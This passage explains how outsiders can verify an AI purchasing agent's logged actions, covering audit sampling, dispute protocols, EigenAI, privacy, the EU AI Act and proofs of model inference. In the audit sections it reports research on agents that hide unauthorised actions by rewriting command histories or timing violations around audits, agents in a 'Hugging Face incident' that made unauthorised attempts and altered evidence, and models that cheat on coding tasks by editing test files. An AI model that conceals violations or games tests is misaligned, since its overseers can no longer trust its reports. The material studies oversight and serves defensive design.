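Sampling therefore suits faults that recur, such as a cheaper model or a wrong temperature setting. An operator who substitutes a cheaper model saves a little on each call, so cheating rarely enough to escape the sample saves very little. But a single false entry can make a forged chair order profitable, so residents should rerun every call that chooses a supplier and sample the rest. If there are 200 supplier calls in a month, rerunning them all costs 3 euros. Replay and rule checks need no model, so residents can apply them to the whole log.

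The formula also assumes that a check always detects a wrong call. If it does so only with probability s, the chance of missing every wrong call rises to (1 − fs)^n. A tolerance test that catches half of the wrong calls it checks needs about twice as many checks for the same chance of detection.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats the choice between different kinds of check as a budget problem. If check k finds a fault with probability s_k, and the checks fail independently, then together they find it with probability

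1 − (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)…(1 − s_k)

The proposed scheduler picks checks by how much each one lowers log(1 − s_k) per unit of cost. Suppose a rule check costs 0.1 cents and finds 30% of bad orders, while re-execution costs 1.5 cents and finds 90%. The scheduler picks the rule check first because it lowers log(1 − s_k) more than twice as much for each cent spent.

The scheduler also randomises its choices, because an agent that can predict the audits can behave well only when one is due. The library shouldn't be able to predict which calls will be audited either, so it should first give a witness the Merkle root of the finished log. A public random number released afterwards selects the calls, and the library supplies each call's inputs and output with a proof that they belong to the log. Residents should count a missing entry as wrong, because otherwise the library could withhold entries that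 would fail the audit.

If thirty residents each check ten calls, they make 300 checks in total, but each resident has to trust the other 29 when they report finding no errors. Anyone can check a reported error by rerunning the call, so it doesn't require the same trust.

### Settling a dispute by halving it

In a dispute protocol, the library publishes a result, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time. If a resident reruns the computation and gets a different result, a referee decides who is right. The referee may have far too little computing power to run the model, but only needs to run one small step:

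1. The library and the resident agree on the program and the starting state. Each sends the referee a hash of its final state, and the two hashes differ.
2. The referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through.
3. If these hashes match, the parties must disagree somewhere in the second half. If not, they disagree somewhere in the first half.
4. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until it is a single step. Both parties now accept the state before that step and disagree about the state after it.
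5. One party supplies the state before the step, and the referee checks it against the agreed hash, runs the step and rejects any party whose result is wrong.

In a computation of eight steps, the parties might agree on state 4, disagree on state 6 and agree on state 5, so the referee runs the step from 5 to 6. Finding the disputed step takes three rounds for eight steps and 20 for about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). Each doubling of the number of steps adds one round.

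A dishonest party can lie about the intermediate states, but wherever it lies, it ends up defending a step that leads from an agreed state to a wrong one. It could also stop answering, so the protocol needs deadlines, and a party that misses one loses the dispute.

The method comes from cryptography, where it is called refereed delegation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, developed it for clients who hand a task to several servers. The main guarantee, given in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), is that the client gets the correct answer as long as one server is honest. A majority vote would fail if all the other servers lied. The researchers also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tried it on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to judging how good a black-box model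 is. A client can do this with less work by using two competing parties, if one of them is honest.

Optimistic rollups use the same arrangement for blockchains. Repeating every transaction on every computer in a blockchain takes a lot of computation, so a rollup executes the transactions elsewhere and posts the result. The blockchain accepts the result unless somebody challenges it in time. In some rollups, a smart contract settles the challenge using the halving procedure, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

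If the library orders the chairs before the waiting period ends, a challenge may succeed only after they are delivered, but if it waits, supplier A's quote may expire. The library could order cheap items immediately and wait only for expensive ones.

### Halving a neural network

The halving is harder with language models because their states are so large. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work at the company Gensyn, adapts the method mainly for disputes about training. In their tests, hashing the weights and training state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every training step.

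In Verde, each party therefore saves only N checkpoints at first. The referee compares their hashes and finds the first interval in which the parties diverge. The parties rerun that interval with N finer checkpoints, and so on until one training step remains. The share of the original work that they repeat is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

or about 5% for N = 20. With N = 100 it falls to 1%, but the checkpoints of the Llama model then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

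In the second phase, the parties split the remaining step into operators, such as a matrix multiplication, and send hashes of each one's inputs and outputs. The referee runs the first operator with matching inputs but different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues say that the method also works for inference, the ordinary use of a trained model. The referee would then settle a dispute over the buying agent's answer by running one operator.

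Two parties have to run the program, which at least doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the computation of the program itself, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. The total includes the overhead of their library of bitwise-deterministic operators, which slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. Without these operators, the referee could rule against an honest party because of a rounding difference. If every party is dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong answers, so the protocol needs at least one honest party that checks the result.

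### EigenAI

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, February 2026) describes a service that lets outsiders challenge a language model's answers. Several co-authors work for Eigen Labs, the company behind the service.

A request to EigenAI fixes the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the sampling settings and the seed. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. It then encrypts the request and the answer and posts them to a public data store. Anyone can dispute the answer until the challenge period ends.

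The dispute goes to a committee of verifiers chosen in proportion to their stake, the money they have deposited and can lose. Each verifier decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs the model again and compares the answers byte for byte. In the example Alves and colleagues give, the answer stands if at least two thirds of the committee find a match. Otherwise the operator loses its stake (called slashing), and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one. Part of the forfeited money goes to the challenger and the verifiers. The system also runs light audits, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun a request but cannot impose a penalty.

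EigenAI doesn't use halving, so every committee member reruns the whole answer. Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the verdict depends on their assumption that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the stake. In refereed delegation, one honest party wins even when outnumbered. Oddly, if 60% of EigenAI's committee confirmed an operator's answer, the operator would still lose its stake, and the majority answer that replaced its own would be the same.

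The evidence for the different parts of the system varies widely:

| Question | Evidence from Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Do repeated runs match? | Measured: all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs gave identical hashes |
| Do they match on another type of GPU? | Measured: none of the comparisons between A100 and H100 matched |
| How much slower is the deterministic version? | Measured: 1.8% more delay for a complete answer |
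| What do disputes cost, and how long do they take? | No results, although they list the cost of verification among the things they evaluate |
| Do penalties deter cheating? | A formula, with no data on challenges or fraud |
| Do receipts cover an agent's tool calls? | Planned |

The hashes cover the logits as well as the text, so the mismatch between GPU types doesn't mean that the text differed. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million. Faulty memory chips also caused some mismatches in the tests until the company switched on error correction.

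The missing tool calls are a serious gap for the chair order, because the three quotes came through them. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *VET Your Agent* that methods of this kind verify one run of a fixed program, while an agent combines many steps, tools and sometimes people.

Because the request is encrypted, the resident can verify the signature and the hashes but can't read the request, and so has no particular reason to challenge it. Unless the library shares the text, the resident has to challenge at random and trust the committee's verdict.

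Alves and colleagues argue that cheating doesn't pay for any reasonable probability of a challenge. Let G be the operator's gain from cheating, S its stake and π the probability of a successful challenge. Cheating then loses money on average if

(1 − π)G − πS < 0, which means π > G/(G + S)

Their payoff diagram gives the limit as G/S instead. The difference is negligible when the stake is much larger than the gain. With a gain of 500 euros and a stake of 50,000, both limits are about 1%. But with a gain of 20,000 euros and a stake of 10,000, the formula requires challenges to succeed 67% of the time, while the diagram requires 200%, which is impossible. Neither limit measures how often anyone will actually challenge.

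### Why nobody checks

Suppose checking a purchase costs a resident c = 2 euros in computing and time, and exposing a false record earns a reward of R = 200 euros. If a share q of purchases is false, a check earns qR − c on average, so checking is profitable only when q is more than c/R, or 1%. If the library cheats less often than that, residents who check for the money stop, and cheating becomes safe again.

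In the standard analysis of this game, the library cheats on a share c/R of purchases, and residents check a share G/(G + S). A larger penalty therefore reduces checking but leaves cheating at 1%, because c/R doesn't depend on S. EigenAI partly avoids this by paying the challenger a share of the forfeited stake, so a larger stake also raises the reward. Having many residents creates another problem, because each can leave the checking to others.

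The town council could escape the cycle by committing to a fixed rate of checks. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this kind of game, in which the auditor commits to a policy and the agents then respond. If the council always checks slightly more than G/(G + S) of purchases, cheating loses money on average. The council then has to keep paying for checks that find nothing, which may be hard to defend at budget time. It would also have to make sure its checkers do the work, for instance by planting a few false records and seeing who reports them.

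The council could also pay two self-interested parties to run the same computation. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) designed payments that give both parties a reason to report the true result, so the client normally doesn't need to verify anything. The council would still pay for every computation twice.

Penalties also lose force if they come late. In an example in *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), each of n independent checks exposes a certain kind of misconduct with probability 2/5, and the penalty L comes only after all n. Misconduct doesn't pay if its gain g satisfies

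g ≤ δ^n × [1 − (3/5)^n] × L

where δ measures how much a loss one period later still matters. More checks make detection more likely but postpone the penalty. With δ = 0.9, one check deters gains up to 0.36L and three checks deter gains up to 0.57L. With five, the limit falls back to 0.54L.

### Audits of an agent that hides evidence

These calculations assume that the auditor controls the chance of detection. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) let the agent reduce that chance. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated their working paper in October without peer review.

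In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history or working through a part of the system with fewer logs. The provider commits in advance to a lottery over evaluators, and the agent knows the odds. Since the provider writes the agent's training objective, it also decides how heavily a detected violation counts against the agent. The agent picks whatever scores best under that objective, after a deduction for the effort of concealment.

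Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it
- the agent can't find out before acting whether an audit will take place
- the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

The audit rate that deters a violation is roughly

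net gain / (chance that an audit still detects it × penalty)

taken for the violation that makes this largest. Suppose the net gain is 50 points, an audit still detects the hidden violation half the time and the penalty is 1,000 points. The provider then has to audit 10% of runs. A penalty of 10,000 points lowers this to 1%. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely and still come out ahead, the detection chance is zero, and no audit rate or penalty is enough. The provider then has to make violations less profitable or concealment harder.

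More auditing can also lower the share of violators who get caught. Suppose the provider audits 10% of runs and 80% of the evidence survives, which gives a catch rate of 8%. If the provider then doubles the audits to 20%, but the agents that still break the rules hide more and only 30% of the evidence survives, the catch rate falls to 6%. An observer therefore can't tell from a drop in detected violations alone whether the agents are behaving better.

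The second condition matters most when audits are rare. An agent that can learn the draw will behave during audits and break the rules the rest of the time, so it never pays the penalty. In a simple version of the argument, if a violation is worth G and learning the draw costs k, this strategy pays unless the audit rate p satisfies

p ≥ 1 − k/G

With G = 100 and k = 20, the provider has to audit 80% of runs, however severe the penalty. Drawing the random number after the agent has acted removes this problem, because the agent can't learn the number in advance.

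Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the grader gave no credit for stopping. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which would have made them lose at most the credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. In their reading, the penalty and the timing of the draw failed, while the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. They suggest giving credit for stopping as one remedy.

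The model is more useful against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest library. A provider can write any penalty into a training objective, but fines on a town employee are limited, and EigenAI can't take more than the operator's stake. Operators therefore have to be audited more often than in the model's best case.

Experiments also cast some doubt on the assumption that agents weigh penalties at all. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing code for the specific tests or by editing the test file. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models in the planned comparison, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. An operator should therefore put the purchasing rule in the buying agent's prompt before spending money on audits, though this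 won't stop an employee from editing the answer afterwards.

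## Privacy, deletion and who may see the log

Every check described so far requires the resident to read at least part of the log. Re-execution needs the whole prompt, and even a rule check needs the quotes and the approved list. Publishing everything would make the resident's work easy, but it would also reveal a lot about the library's staff, suppliers and defences.

### What a public log of the chair order reveals

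The librarian's request contains her name and phone number. If she explains why she wants chairs with a firm back, it may also contain something about a reader's health. The quotes show that supplier A charges the library a discounted price of 41 euros, which A may not want its other customers to see. The tool calls contain account names and the addresses of internal systems, which would help someone break into them. The library may not be allowed to record some of the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log partly because a provider's contract may forbid logging it. An observer who re-executes a step can then compare only the proposed action.

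Suppliers can also exploit information in the log. If A learns from the published quotes that B asked 44 euros, it can ask 43.90 next time and still be cheaper than B, which would cost the library another 87 euros for 30 chairs. B might instead undercut A, which would save the library money. But if the suppliers had secretly agreed on their prices, they could use the published quotes to check whether anyone had broken the agreement. A supplier that knows about the 1,500-euro limit in the purchasing rule can also ask 49.99 euros a chair, which keeps the total at 1,499.70 euros and avoids staff approval.

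A supplier that has the buying agent's prompt and open-weight model can run the agent on its own computer, try hundreds of wordings for its quote and send the one that wins most often. The resident needs the same files to re-execute the run, so the library can't publish them for residents without also giving them to suppliers. The library could publish a hash of the prompt before the purchase and the prompt itself only after replacing it. Suppliers would then study an outdated prompt, but the resident might have to wait months to check the order.

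### Why a hash doesn't hide a phone number

Suppose the library publishes a hash of the librarian's phone number instead of the number itself. Although nobody can reverse the hash function, anyone can hash guesses until one matches. If nine digits are unknown, there are a billion possibilities, and a computer that tries ten million a second can check them all in less than two minutes. A price of up to 100 euros is even easier to guess, because there are only 10,000 possible amounts in whole cents.

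The usual repair is a salt, a random value that the library hashes together with the data:

c = H(salt, phone number)

The result c is a commitment, a short published value that fixes the data without revealing it. With a random 16-byte salt, an attacker has to guess the salt as well as the number, and trying every salt at a billion guesses a second would take about 10^22 years. When the library shows an auditor the number, it also reveals the salt, so the auditor can recompute c. The library can't substitute a different number, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

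The salt has to stay secret until the library reveals the value, whereas password databases often store it next to the hash. A salt stored that way only stops an attacker from testing one guess against all the passwords at once. Each value also needs its own salt, or revealing one phone number would expose all the others to guessing.

A secret key can replace the salts. The library computes a keyed hash of every value with the same key, so it has only one secret to store. The same phone number always gives the same commitment, so an observer can see that one person placed four orders without learning who it was, whereas with fresh salts the four commitments look unrelated. The pattern helps check rules that count repeated purchases, but it can also identify a person whose habits are known. If the library reveals the key to prove one value, anyone who learns the key can test guesses for all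 the others.

### Publishing only the fields a rule needs

The library can also keep most of the data out of the log from the start. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system from the company Aurite that does this one field at a time. The system runs only in a few private pilots. Before an agent acts, its software sends a description of the action to a server, which applies the rules and writes the log. The software sends a field unchanged if a rule needs it and it identifies nobody. If a rule needs a field that identifies someone, the software sends only a less revealing value computed from it, which Oswal calls a projection. All other fields stay with the agent.

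In the worked example, an agent tries to email Jane.Doe@Customer.COM with two attachments and the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary". The server receives the domain customer.com, the size of the message and the number of attachments. This is enough to apply a rule about emailing outside the company, and neither Jane Doe's name nor the subject leaves the agent's computer.

For the chair order, the same method could look like this:

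| Field | What reaches the log | What the resident can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | 1,230 euros | – |
| Supplier | "On the approved list: yes" | Whether the supplier really is on the list, or gets every order |
| Librarian's name | Nothing | Whether she was allowed to ask for chairs |
| Text of the request | Nothing | Whether the order matches the request |

The resident can still evaluate the purchasing rule, but one of the rule's inputs is now a "yes" that the library's own software computed. Re-execution is impossible because the prompt is gone.

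Oswal tested the classification on the company's own set of rules, which had 19 fields for five kinds of action. Eleven fields went to the server unchanged, six were sent as projections and two were not sent. The projections still reveal some information. The domain of an email address can identify the recipient's organisation, though not the person, and a long series of domains shows whom the sender deals with. The address of a specialist medical service reveals the kind of case even without a patient's name.

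An early version was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because it recognised only purely numerical identifiers and a few standard formats. The developers now drop the last part of every path, which means that nobody can write a rule that allows only certain file types. Oswal concludes that dropping a whole component is safer than trying to clean it.

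The log also contains a hash of all the original fields, which the agent's software computes before it removes anything. The company can therefore change what it discloses without invalidating old entries, and an auditor who later obtains the full data can check it against the hash. But the hash is unsalted, so an outsider can check a guess in the same way. In the email example, the hashes of the two attachments would make guessing impractical for anyone without the files, but an email with no attachments and a predictable subject lacks that protection. Because a single hash covers all the fields, the library must also reveal every field to prove one. With a separate salted commitment for each field, it could prove the price and keep the name secret.

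The server also can't tell whether the agent's software hashed the true data. Oswal considers this risk tolerable because the software belongs to the customer, who would be forging evidence about itself. That may reassure a company that wants to show its partners a clean record, but it doesn't help the resident, who suspects that the library wants such a forgery.

### One key for each entry

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full data but encrypt it. The operator derives a key for each batch of entries from one master secret, then a key for each entry from the batch key:

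K_t = D(master secret, batch t)

k_{t,i} = D(K_t, entry i)

D is a function that anyone can compute forwards but not backwards. If an auditor is investigating three entries out of a thousand, the library hands over three entry keys. The auditor can decrypt those entries and check them against the published root, but can't work out any other key from the three.

This protection depends on the auditor asking only for single keys. A court that orders the library to hand over a batch key can read the whole batch, which held 100 entries in the main tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise selective disclosure only when the audit is cooperative.

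What the observer loses depends on what is being checked. The three quotes and the order are enough to check the chair purchase against the 1,500-euro limit. Checking the limit on a supplier's total over 30 days requires every order to that supplier in the period, and the library could withhold the key to one of them. The resident can still read the entry's time and the name of the tool, see that an order exists, and ask for its key, but the library would have to promise in advance to release it.

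The simplest arrangement is to give the town's auditor every key and the public none. The auditor can then run all the checks, including re-execution, but residents have to trust the result. They can rely on the auditor somewhat less if the auditor reports the log's root, because they can compare it with the root the witnesses signed and so know that the auditor examined the same log. If the auditor also publishes a verdict for each entry, a second auditor can repeat the work and identify the first entry on which they disagree.

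### Erasure from an append-only log

Suppose the librarian leaves her job and asks the town to erase her personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right, with exceptions, such as when a law requires the data to be kept. Supplier A can't use it to have its price erased, because the regulation protects people, not companies. If the librarian's name is in entry 3, deleting it breaks the hash chain, and an observer can't tell the lawful deletion from tampering.

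The library can avoid the conflict by putting only a salted commitment to the name in the log and storing the name and the salt elsewhere. When the librarian asks for erasure, the library deletes both. The chain stays intact, and the resident can still confirm that entry 3 existed, when the library wrote it and that nobody has replaced it. If the library committed to each field separately, the resident can also still read the price and the quotes and apply the purchasing rule to them. However, nobody can check what the erased field contained or re-execute any step whose prompt contained the name.

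Encrypted entries work in a similar way, because the text is unreadable without the key. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, deleting an entry's key is not enough, since the library can derive it again from the batch key. They say the library must also destroy or replace the batch key. The master secret reproduces the batch key by the same formula, so the library would have to destroy or replace the master secret too, after re-encrypting everything it wanted to keep. Independent random keys would avoid the problem, and a million of them at 32 bytes each take up 32 MB. The log must also not contain an unsalted hash of the text, or anyone could still confirm a guess at the text after the key was gone. Deletion does not remove copies that residents have already downloaded.

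Kroehl claims that keyed commitments reconcile permanent verification with the right to erasure. In his protocol, the public record contains only a commitment to each organisation's identity, and once the key is destroyed, nobody can link the commitment to anyone. The record stays intact, but observers can no longer confirm that the organisation was real, so the result is no longer fully recomputable.

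European data-protection authorities have been more cautious. The French authority, CNIL, advised in 2018 that anyone who has to put personal data on a blockchain should preferably use a commitment, or failing that a keyed hash or encrypted data. It considered that deleting the secret material comes close to erasure, but did not call the two equivalent. In draft guidelines on blockchains published in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, generally treats encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal. It advises against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles, and warns that if the designers did not provide for deletion, complying could mean deleting the whole chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise make no legal claim for their method, because its legal status depends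 on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data and whether the remaining details still point to a person. A town library should therefore keep names out of the public record, even in encrypted form.

### Adding up amounts that nobody can read

Elections show that strangers can sometimes recompute a result without seeing the inputs. Helios, a web-based voting system by the software engineer Ben Adida, publishes every encrypted vote beside the voter's name or number. Anyone can combine the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. Since its second version, Helios has used homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. In simplified form, the encryption of a number m is a pair of values:

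E(m) = (g^r, g^m · y^r)

Here g is a public number, y is the election's public key and r is a fresh random number that hides m. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two encryptions, part by part, adds the numbers inside them:

E(a) · E(b) = (g^(r+s), g^(a+b) · y^(r+s)) = E(a + b)

If three people vote 1, 0 and 1, anyone can multiply the three published ciphertext pairs to get an encryption of 2. The trustees, who hold the secret key, decrypt only this product and publish a proof that they did so correctly. Each ballot also carries a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a permitted value, so nobody can get an encryption of 100 counted.

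The voter also needs to know that the encrypted ballot contains the right vote. After Helios encrypts the ballot, the voter can either cast or audit it. In an audit, Helios reveals how it produced the encryption, the voter checks the result, and Helios discards that ballot and prepares a new one. A program that encrypts the wrong vote can't predict which ballots the voter will audit.

The library could use the same method for its 30-day limit. Suppose it encrypts the amounts of the two 900-euro orders. A resident multiplies the two ciphertexts and gets an encryption of 1,800. The library decrypts this total and proves that the decryption is correct, so everyone sees that the total exceeded 1,500 euros without seeing either amount. The supplier knows what it charged, so it could check its own entries much as a voter does. Each amount would also need a proof that it isn't negative, because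 a false order for −300 euros would bring the total back to the limit.

Totals can still reveal individual amounts. If the library publishes its spending for a month in which it bought only from A and B, each of them can subtract its own sales and learn the other's. The method also works only for sums. Running a language model requires multiplying hidden values by one another at every step, which this encryption can't do.

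The International Association for Cryptologic Research has elected its board with Helios since 2010. In 2025, one of its trustees lost a secret key, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to void the election. Any two of its three trustees can now decrypt a result. A library that encrypts its log should split its keys in a similar way, because losing them would end all later audits of the contents. Splitting also prevents one person from reading everything, but it makes erasure harder, since the library has to be sure that too few shares remain to decrypt the log.

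### Two agencies, each with half of the answer

The separation that protects people's privacy sometimes also prevents an audit. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that links each registered agent to a real person without revealing that person's identity to the services the agent uses. They work for organisations that take part in the system. They wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements.

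A person proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, another government body. The Center links the number to the public key of the person's agent. Neither body alone can match the agent to the person, so a legal authority tracing an agent has to obtain the number from the Center and then the name from the ministry.

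Each agency can log its own step. But at present nobody, including an oversight body, can combine the two logs to follow a trace from the agent to the person, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the secret. He and colleagues explicitly give up any claim to end-to-end auditing. The person is not notified, and neither agency can tell from its own step that anyone has learned a name. Nothing technical stops the state from improperly compelling both agencies.

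They suggest an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs under its own legal restrictions. A weaker public check would compare only totals, without names. If the Center reported handing over 40 numbers in a month and the ministry reported resolving 55 of the Center's numbers, something would be wrong. But matching totals would not show that the requests were lawful.

In this system, agents that start under a parent agent can share its key, and their signatures then look the same as the parent's. If the library's three agents shared a key, an observer could trace an order to the library but not to the buying agent.

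### Models that outsiders can't run

Even with the complete log, the resident can't re-execute a hosted model, because its provider keeps the weights private. The provider could help in other ways, but they all require somebody to trust it.

The provider could sign every answer together with a hash of the request. Then the library could no longer replace A with B in the answer, and the resident could verify this without the weights. But the signature shows only what the provider sent, so the resident would have to trust the provider about which model produced it. The library could still ask several times and log only the answer it liked.

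Alternatively, the provider could let an appointed auditor rerun logged requests on the provider's computers. The provider would publish a hash of the weights at the time of the order, and the auditor would confirm that the rerun used the same weights. The auditor would need access to both the library's prompts and the provider's system, and the public would receive only a verdict. The auditor can't rerun requests to a model the provider has deleted, so the contract should require the provider to keep the weights for as long as the library keeps the log.

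For a public body, it is simpler to use an open-weight model for the few steps that residents should be able to re-execute, such as the choice of a supplier. If only a hosted model is good enough, the library can still offer the public a replay and a rule check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, but mainly for the benefit of the companies involved and the authorities. Three articles contain the main duties:

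| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who build the system or have it built | Make it record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, monitor the system and cooperate with the authorities |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three purposes for the records, which are to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The article doesn't require records that would let someone repeat a decision. A log could serve all three purposes without containing a seed or a full prompt.

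The six months are a minimum, and a system's purpose may require longer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. If a resident asks about a purchase after seven months, the library may therefore have lawfully deleted the entries.

The articles don't prescribe a log format or protection against tampering. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written in the spring of 2026 by the developer of a log-signing tool, found two technical standards in draft and none finished. The developer argues that a log that can be edited undetected has no value as evidence, and that signed, chained records would satisfy Article 12. The first claim is sound, but the second goes further than the articles, which don't say what would be enough.

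These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the National Law Review reports entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

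Buying chairs is probably not a high-risk use, so the library's purchasing agents would fall outside these rules even then. If the library used agents to screen job applicants, it would normally have to keep logs and tell the applicants it was using such a system. Article 26 would also require it, as a public authority, to register the system's use. But none of the three articles would give applicants or other members of the public a right to read the logs. They would need another legal basis, such as a national freedom-of-information law, or the library would have to choose to publish the logs.

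## Proofs and attested hardware in place of re-execution

Every resident who checks by re-execution needs the prompt, the weights and a large GPU. The library could instead publish evidence that it ran the right model on the right input, either as a mathematical proof or as a statement signed by the processor.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose the library claims that multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives C. Computing the product again in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. A resident can instead pick a random vector v and test whether

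A(Bv) = Cv

This takes 3n² multiplications, or about 50 million instead of 69 billion for n = 4,096. If C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ, as long as the library had no access to v before it output C.

The resident still needs all three matrices for this test. Proof systems remove that need by combining random tests with commitments. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one from the company MoonMath.ai. It proves the statement

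y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the seed, and W the weights fixed by a published commitment. The main steps are:

1. The library converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, in which every rounding step has exactly one result.
2. It publishes the Merkle root of the converted weights.
3. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values, layer by layer.
4. Each operation becomes an equation between those values. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
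5. The software merges the equations into a few, using random multipliers that it computes from a hash of the commitments. The library can't predict the multipliers when it commits, so it can't make two errors cancel out.
6. The resident checks the merged equations and inspects the committed values at some random positions.

Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, under the usual assumptions about the hash function.

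Sable calculates with remainders after division by a prime p of about 2.1 billion, because processors handle numbers of that size quickly. False equations can pass in this arithmetic. If p were 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1 would pass, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Solberg therefore adds limits to every equation to keep both sides below p.

For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and a 4,096-token text, the resident downloads a 135 MiB proof and checks it in 19 seconds on one CPU core. Re-execution would need about 64 GB of weights and a GPU to run them. The proof uses exact arithmetic, so no tolerance test is necessary.

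Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens, so one proof takes less computing time than re-execution once about 50 residents want to check the same call. Solberg estimates that a proof for a request of this length costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving 10,000 such calls a month would cost the library about $640, and proving only the 200 that choose a supplier would cost about $13.

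The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which often behaves differently from the 16-bit original. On a standard set of texts, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, but accuracy on two common tests fell by at most 1.7 points for two related Qwen3 models. Because the outputs can differ, the library must use the whole-number version to place the order. If it uses the original and converts the model afterwards, it may be unable to prove the order it placed.

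### Hiding the weights or the prompt

A zero-knowledge proof adds random values to whatever it reveals, so the resident learns only that the statement is true. Sable doesn't add them, so each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids the leak by checking the committed weights inside the proof. Outsiders can see which positions the proof checked, but not what they contained. The encoded weights take about 32 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of storage.

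Secrecy also reduces the resident's protection. Anyone can check an open model by computing the commitment from the developer's files and comparing it with the published one. If the model is closed, residents learn that the same weights produced every order, but somebody could have trained those weights to favour supplier A. A hidden prompt could also contain the sentence "choose supplier A". The library should therefore publish the agent's instructions and hide only personal details. In principle, a proof could show that the hidden prompt consists of the published instructions, the three quotes and a phone number made up only of digits.

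The rule check is a much smaller program, so it is easier to prove that it ran correctly. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can produce such a proof for an ordinary program while keeping the inputs hidden. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zkVM to show that an agent is running the program its owner registered. The library could use one to prove that its purchasing rule returned "permit" for the committed quotes, without showing residents any prices.

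A resident who has the weights and the prompt but no GPU can also hand the computation to two servers and verify the answer. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method for this in which neither server can read the resident's question unless the two work together. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way takes 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB.

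### What proofs of language models have cost

Early proofs were far too slow for an agent. One system from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, so a 300-token answer would have taken about nine days. In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* still described proving as a bottleneck that limited verifiable agents to attested hardware and dispute protocols, citing 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. That figure comes from a single processor core, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, so it can't be compared directly with GPU times.

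Newer systems save work by proving many tokens at once, since the model can read a finished text in one pass, as in the tolerance tests. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's whole transcript, including its tool calls. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves complete answers; most of the team works for Lagrange Labs, which develops the system. Both teams compare their results with those of *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which proved a single step of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

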